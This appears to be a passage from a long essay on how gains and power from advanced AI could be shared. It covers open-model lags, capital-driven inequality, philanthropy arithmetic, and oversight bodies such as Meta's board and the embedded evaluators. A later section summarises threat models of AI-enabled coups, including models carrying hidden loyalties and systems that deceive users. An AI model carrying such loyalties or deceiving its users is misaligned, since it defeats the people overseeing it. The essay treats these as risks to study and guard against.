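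The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train models on questions they haven't seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

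Even ten months is short by historical standards. If an innovator's profit shrinks by 20% a year, it lasts about five years on average. An AI developer can keep charging more than its followers by replacing its model before they match it, but then it has to keep paying to develop new models.

The evidence from prices is less dramatic. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared what developers charged in July for a mix of 90% input and 10% output. The median leading open model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. But GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a low price for each piece of text doesn't help a customer if the task then takes more text or fails. The 15% difference is small partly because somebody has to pay for the computers even when the model is free.

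There is little public evidence on profit margins. Anthropic's recent operating loss includes spending on future models, so it may earn a healthy margin on the ones it already sells. Its listing value of about $1.1 trillion would be reasonable if investors expected it to earn $55 billion a year and valued it at twenty times profit. It would also be reasonable if the company had a 5.5% chance of becoming the imagined $20 trillion company and would otherwise be worth nothing, ignoring the years investors would have to wait. Investors therefore seem to take premise 1 seriously without treating it as likely for any one company.

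### What could keep the gains with the leader

AI may stay expensive if computing power is scarce. If the leader has reserved four-fifths of the suitable chips, its rivals can serve only about a fifth of the demand, even with an open model as good as the leader's. The leader wouldn't necessarily keep the extra revenue, because chipmakers and power companies would raise their own prices.

Scale also favours the leader. A model that costs $100 billion to train works out at $100 per customer if a billion people pay for it, and $2,000 if 50 million do. A smaller developer with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money. Open models weaken this advantage only while somebody is willing to pay for training and give the result away.

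The biggest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own development. If the leading developer's AI makes its research ten times faster, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. Followers might speed up as much four months later, and they could learn from the leader's products in the meantime. But for those four months only the leader would have a far better system, perhaps long enough to win most of the market or buy up the scarce chips.

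The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against a lasting monopoly under present conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research. Premise 1 is a reasonable assumption for planning, but a doubtful forecast about any particular company. It is more plausible as a forecast about the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres as a group.

### Inequality when machines can do all the work

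Trammell and Patel argue that those owners could end up with nearly everything, even if no single company dominates. At present, capital needs workers. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so as the rich accumulate more machines, each machine earns less and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries at roughly 20% to 40%. Once robots and AI can do any job, the owners can keep adding machines without running short of workers, and almost all income goes to capital.

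Capital is already distributed much less equally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They think full automation could push the Gini for income to about 0.95, and higher still if the rich save more and earn better returns. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

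They think better returns are likely because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic, one such company, has since listed and opened to small investors, but only once it was already enormous.

Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If workers were no longer needed, Malawi's income relative to America's would depend mainly on how much capital each country started with. The farmer could become richer in absolute terms only if cheap goods or other people's money reached her.

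Trammell has since qualified this forecast. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that a machine can't supply them because the human is part of what people want. Live performance may be one. If rich people spend a growing share of their money on such goods, workers will keep some of the income, but workers in rural Malawi probably won't receive it.

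Other critics doubt that today's shares will be worth anything. *Dos Capital* collects several of these replies, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who asks why superintelligent systems would respect human property law. Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not reliably survived changes of this size. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly criticizes people who expect to swap OpenAI shares for moons. An aligned AI would not ignore human property rights against its developer's wishes, so Yudkowsky's objection matters less if alignment succeeds. Habryka's objection still applies, because the developer or a government could use an obedient AI to take other people's property.

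### The argument from abundance

The case against premise 5 starts from the same enormous growth. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine warned that AI could make today's differences in wealth permanent, but he did not expect this to make everyone poor. He calculated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. This would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months, or 320 years if it doubled every 20 years.

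The blogger Scott Alexander takes the same arithmetic further. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that the worst outcome for his readers is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, argues that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth is enough to keep people without savings as well off as they are now. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to manage 1%.

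Alexander was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley, and the American figures may be a poor guide for anyone else. Governments do most of their redistribution within their own borders, and much American charity goes to churches, universities and hospitals in the United States. Alexander also accepts that people who lose their jobs early could suffer badly before the economy has grown enough to make helping them cheap.

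The argument depends on money becoming less valuable to its owner as he gets more of it. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already has. On that assumption, a dollar is worth a billion times as much to a stranger with $10,000 as to an owner with $10 trillion. The owner should then give if he cares about the stranger's welfare more than a billionth as much as his own.

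If this owner gave away 1% once, the gift would be $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of the world's eight billion people. Invested at 5%, $12.50 would earn about 63 cents a year. If the money went only to the poorest 800 million people, each would get $125, which would help but would not support anyone for long.

Now suppose he gives $100 billion every year. At a 5% return, his $10 trillion fortune earns $500 billion a year, so he can pay each person in the world $12.50 annually and still get richer. But paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $8 trillion, 16 times his income. Even his fortune, far larger than any today, is too small for the argument to work worldwide.

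Giving away 1% a year would help people much more after growth. If his fortune grew a hundredfold to $1,000 trillion, the gift would pay everyone $1,250 a year, roughly twice the average income in Malawi now. Under the same assumption, it would reduce his welfare no more than before, because losing 1% of any fortune feels about as bad as losing $100 does to someone with $10,000.

### A company has no point at which it has enough

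The duty of an ordinary Delaware board to seek long-term value for shareholders has no upper limit, so the trillionth dollar of profit counts as much as the first. Even if the directors thought the shareholders had plenty, they could not safely give away half the profit for that reason unless the company were a public benefit corporation.

A return cap would create an artificial point beyond which investors gain nothing more. That is partly why Alexander admired the capped-profit structure that OpenAI had from 2019 to 2025. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, he called it "about as socially responsible as you can get" for an AI company.

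The best reply to this objection is that shareholders can give even if the company can't. If the imagined company paid out its whole $1 trillion profit, and founders with 10% of the shares gave away 80% of what they received, $80 billion a year would go to charity without a board vote or a risk of lawsuits. That is about seven times what the company would give at the usual corporate rate. The example is plausible, since Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes.

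Personal giving can't fully replace a gift from the company. In this example, the other 90% of the profit goes to people who have promised nothing and to pension funds whose managers must serve their members. Each shareholder may also hope that the others will pay. Even if the company itself does not share, a good part of its profits could still reach the public, depending on who owns it.

### Wants that grow with wealth

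Some of the things money buys stop mattering once a person has enough of them. One commenter on Laine's essay asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Others answered that more resources could buy a longer life, or greater intelligence and energy. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with a project of his own may value the second galaxy as much as the first. For him, the value of a dollar does not fall as he gets richer, so the factor of a billion no longer applies. He will give 1% only if he cares enough about other people to give up 1% of his project.

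Status is a different problem because it depends on what other people have. If two owners with $10 trillion each both want to be the richest person alive, the first to give away $100 billion falls behind unless the other gives as much. Such owners might agree to a joint pledge or even a tax, much as companies might sign a windfall clause if their rivals signed too. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander adds that people can win status in other ways, such as by making a large gift.

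These objections show that owners may keep wanting more, though the pledges by Anthropic's founders suggest that not all of them do. An owner who still wants more only has to care a little about other people to give 1%, and most people seem to care that much. It is less clear whether the few who end up with the money will.

### Owners who give and owners who save

Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect those few to be less generous than average. When almost all income comes from capital, the people who save most gradually come to own most of the world, along with those who started richest and took the right amount of risk. An owner who gives away 1% of his wealth every year has 37% as much after a century as an otherwise identical owner who gives nothing, and less than 1% as much after 500 years.

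This matters only to people who care about their share. If capital earns 20% a year, an owner who gives away 1% of it each year still gets richer by almost 19% a year. That is plenty if he wants to live well or pay for a hospital, but it may not be enough if he is competing for control of something. Trammell and Patel also consider a country that attracts so much capital that it outgrows the rest of the world and can threaten other countries. Owners and governments that feared this would have a reason to reinvest everything.

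They conclude that unless the rich become "unprecedentedly philanthropic", only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality becoming extreme. Alexander thinks governments are fairly likely to tax the rich heavily enough in the end, because voters will be less patient with unemployed plutocrats than with entrepreneurs. But capital can move between countries. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new money into the other. The other would have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

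Generous owners can avoid falling behind only by handing over the capital itself. A charitable trust that owns shares and spends slowly can grow with everyone else's capital. Trammell and Patel expect such trusts to receive a growing part of the world's income. But people in need have to wait while the trust saves.

### What it costs to make a gift secure

Laine worries mainly that people will come to depend on the benevolence of whoever is in charge. He argues that governments have treated people well partly because they needed their work, and that this reason will disappear once machines replace workers. He therefore wants people to secure that benevolence while they still have some leverage. Losing that leverage affects politics as well as money. A commenter on his essay who prefers his view to Alexander's thinks that altruism towards distant strangers depends on unpredictable cultural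 forces and might not survive the changes that superintelligence would bring.

The farmer who receives $1,250 a year from the owner of $1,000 trillion is much richer than before. But the owner or his heirs can stop paying at any time, and by then she may have no way to earn a living. She would be safer if she owned the capital that produced the income.

That would cost him far more. At a 5% return, an income of $1,250 requires $25,000 of capital. Giving that much to each of eight billion people would take $200 trillion, a fifth of his fortune instead of a hundredth. He would have to care much more about strangers to justify giving up a fifth, so the argument from abundance supports revocable payments much better than it supports secure ones.

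The difference would shrink if capital earned more. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. At 50%, each person would need only $2,500 of capital, which the owner could provide by giving up 2% of his fortune once. The farmer would still have to avoid spending the capital and would depend on courts and governments to protect her ownership.

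## Why giving up power is harder than giving away money

AI companies have promised outsiders far more money than power. Power here means control over what the most capable AI systems do, who may use them, and who can overrule the company that runs them. By late 2026, outsiders had gained several ways to advise or inspect the leading developers but very little ability to stop them.

### An income without a say

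Suppose the imagined company comes to earn $100 trillion a year and divides it all equally among the world's people. The farmer in Malawi would receive $12,500 a year, roughly twenty times the average income there now. The company would still choose whether her government may use its AI in the army or the courts, and whether a journalist investigating the company may use it at all. The farmer could not vote on these choices or appeal to anyone who could reverse them.

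Giving the public shares without votes transfers money but not power. A company can also give up power without giving away money. It could keep its whole profit but agree that a panel appointed by many governments must approve each new model. The farmer would receive no money, but she would gain a small say through her government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for something close to the farmer's position. People keep their wealth, or even get richer, but lose influence over the economy and the state. Fast growth could hide the loss.

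A company can share power over its AI without loosening the limits on how people use it. It has good reason to refuse a customer who wants help building a weapon. But somebody has to decide which uses are too dangerous, and the company can share that decision with others.

### What a veto costs shareholders

A developer that gives away $100 billion knows how much it is giving up, but what it loses by giving other people a veto over its decisions is much harder to estimate, because that depends on how they use the veto later.

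Suppose an outside panel can delay any new model for a year, and does so once a decade on average. If each delay costs the company $200 billion in profit, the average cost is $20 billion a year, which would take about $400 billion off the company's value at twenty times profit. Now suppose each delay also brings a 5% chance that a rival captures the company's whole $20 trillion business. The expected cost rises to $120 billion a year and the loss of value to about $2.4 trillion. A permanent promise to give away a tenth of all profits would cost less, about $2 trillion. Nobody could know in advance whether the 5% figure was right.

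A veto is also hard to reverse. A board that gives away $100 billion this year can give nothing next year, but it can't take back a permanent veto. If the board keeps the right to cancel the veto, the panel has a reason to avoid using it on anything important.

Directors who serve shareholders have stronger reasons to refuse to grant a broad veto than to refuse a modest gift. The business judgment rule would probably protect a limited veto if the board expected it to make customers or governments trust the company more. Delaware's statute leaves management to the board unless the charter provides otherwise, so a broad veto would be safer in the charter than in an ordinary contract.

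Some companies permanently give up one kind of control by releasing open-weight models, which they can't recall. But the best open models still trail the best closed ones, and the largest open models need computers the farmer doesn't have, so she would have no more influence over the strongest systems than before.

### Founders who keep their votes

Founders may keep control even when other shareholders want them to give it up. Anthropic's founders kept enough votes that public shareholders can't overrule them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. They may believe this protects the company's mission from investors. Still, they were more willing to pledge most of their money to charity than to give up their votes.

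The duty to shareholders can restrain founders like these. Suppose a founder tells the imagined company to give a political ally free use of AI that it could sell for $50 billion. The other shareholders could sue, much as eBay sued over craigslist, and the founder would need to show that the deal was fair to the company. The duty doesn't help when an abuse of power is lawful and profitable, because the shareholders then have no grounds to sue. People outside the company couldn't sue under it in either case.

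### When governments no longer need workers

Outsiders can influence a company through their governments, but Laine warned that governments will have less reason to treat people well once they no longer need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to states' reliance on citizens for taxes and soldiers, which they say has pushed states to pay for schools and expand political rights. They argue that AI could end this reliance without anybody planning to seize power.

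In a country whose workers provide $800 billion of its $1 trillion in yearly tax revenue, a month-long general strike would cost the government about $67 billion. If AI takes over most of the work and companies pay most of the tax, workers might provide only $50 billion. The same strike would then cost the government about $4 billion, and the factories would keep running.

Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on them can't mistreat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken both limits on government power. They add that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not solve the problem, because people could become less necessary even if the system worked as intended.

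Countries that live off oil are the closest existing comparison. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government that needs its people less can become more independent of them, but these countries have varied widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare the two in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) and argue that rulers share more when they fear losing power. Norway, which shared its oil income widely, was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

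People can keep some influence without paying much tax, as long as they can vote a government out or threaten it with revolt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. AI would weaken the threat of revolt more than the power of the vote, at least while elections still decide who governs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who noticed their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be difficult, because companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of that profit to shape policy and public opinion.

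### How a few people could seize control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and an army might later use that model without knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could keep the strongest system to itself and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks better than any opponent.

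Solving alignment could make this danger worse, since an aligned AI will also carry out its developer's bad intentions. OpenAI's staff overruled the company's leaders in 2023, but a company that ran on such AI would have no staff able to do that.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, so the argument relies on reasoning about how one might work rather than on past cases. Such a coup also seems to require a group with a large lead or secret access to other people's systems. If five companies have similar AI, a government can use the AI of four to resist the fifth. The leading developers' leads are short in 2026, which offers some protection as long as that remains true.

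Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to its strongest capabilities. The last two would require a developer to give up some power.

### Why a company might concede early

Governments still control courts, police and armies. They can tax a company or take it over, and the company can't easily move its data centres abroad. This gives directors a selfish reason to share some power before anyone forces them to.

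Suppose the imagined company's directors see a 10% chance that a government will seize the company without paying for it. The expected loss is $2 trillion. A veto that halves the risk of seizure saves $1 trillion, so shareholders gain overall if it lowers the company's value by $400 billion, but lose if it lowers it by $2.4 trillion. The directors would have more reason to offer the veto while the government can do without their AI, because the government's army and tax revenue may later depend on the company.

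A dispute in 2026 showed how a government can press an AI company. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google, OpenAI, xAI and others signed agreements for classified use. Google's agreement allows the military to use its models for any lawful government purpose.

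The pressure pushed companies to give up control to one country's defence department, that of the United States. American voters have some indirect influence over that department, but the farmer in Malawi has none. The case supports the claim that states still have leverage over AI companies, but gives little reason to expect them to use it to share power widely.

Some company leaders have asked for outside control. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, wants the US government to set up a standards body for companies that build the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. If the body could forbid a release, it would have a veto, but by law rather than because the companies chose to grant it.

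### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders later tried to negotiate more independence because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

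Outsiders therefore gained no veto or say in decisions, and there is no sign that they gained a right to information. The laboratory's founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay, because Google already owned it. The founders of Ben & Jerry's were in a better position because they had secured their separate board in the sale agreement.

Hassabis set a condition when he sold DeepMind to Google. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, it was meant to prevent military uses like those that Google's Pentagon agreement of April 2026 allows. Google also publicly promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

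The Pentagon agreement went ahead although more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over it. London staff began campaigning for a union in May, but Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks instead.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. The person who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

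### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders a narrow veto over its content decisions. Its Oversight Board, founded in 2020, is a group of independent experts who review what the company removes or leaves up. If they overturn a decision about a post, Meta must comply, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta must also respond to their policy recommendations, but it can reject them (Quartz, 2026).

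The Oversight Board (2026) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already follows 74% of them. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* says Meta has implemented 75%, which probably overstates the board's influence, since the board's own figure includes unfinished work and things Meta says it was already doing.

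Meta's oversight board had less influence over the biggest change. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began ending Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened the company's rules on subjects such as immigration. The board criticised him in April for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, but had no power to reverse the decision.

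Meta later asked the Oversight Board for advice on extending the replacement, notes written by users, to other countries. In March 2026 the board recommended that Meta skip or delay the rollout in countries with armed conflicts, repressive governments or upcoming major elections. It did not tell Meta to halt the plan (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

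Meta also pays for the board. It considered ending its support, then added $13 million in May 2026 to keep the board running through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to pay more. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. That annual minimum is about 0.05% of the $62 billion Meta earned that year.

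An AI company could accept a similar arrangement. A panel might order it to restore a journalist's wrongly suspended account, while the company still decided which models to build and which governments to serve.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress, but Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

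Embedded evaluators gain information and might discover that a new model deceives its users, but the pledges appear to leave the company free to release it anyway. Their influence depends on whether they can publish a warning without permission and whether the company can dismiss them for it. An evaluator who can warn regulators or the press might delay a dangerous release even without a veto, while one who reports only to the company's managers is more like a consultant.

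Later that month President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

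Neither the auditor nor the board committee gives the public a veto, because the auditor only gains information and the committee belongs to the company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which may give the government a say. A company that ignored its auditor would risk angering a president who can influence federal contracts and regulation, but he could also choose to do nothing.
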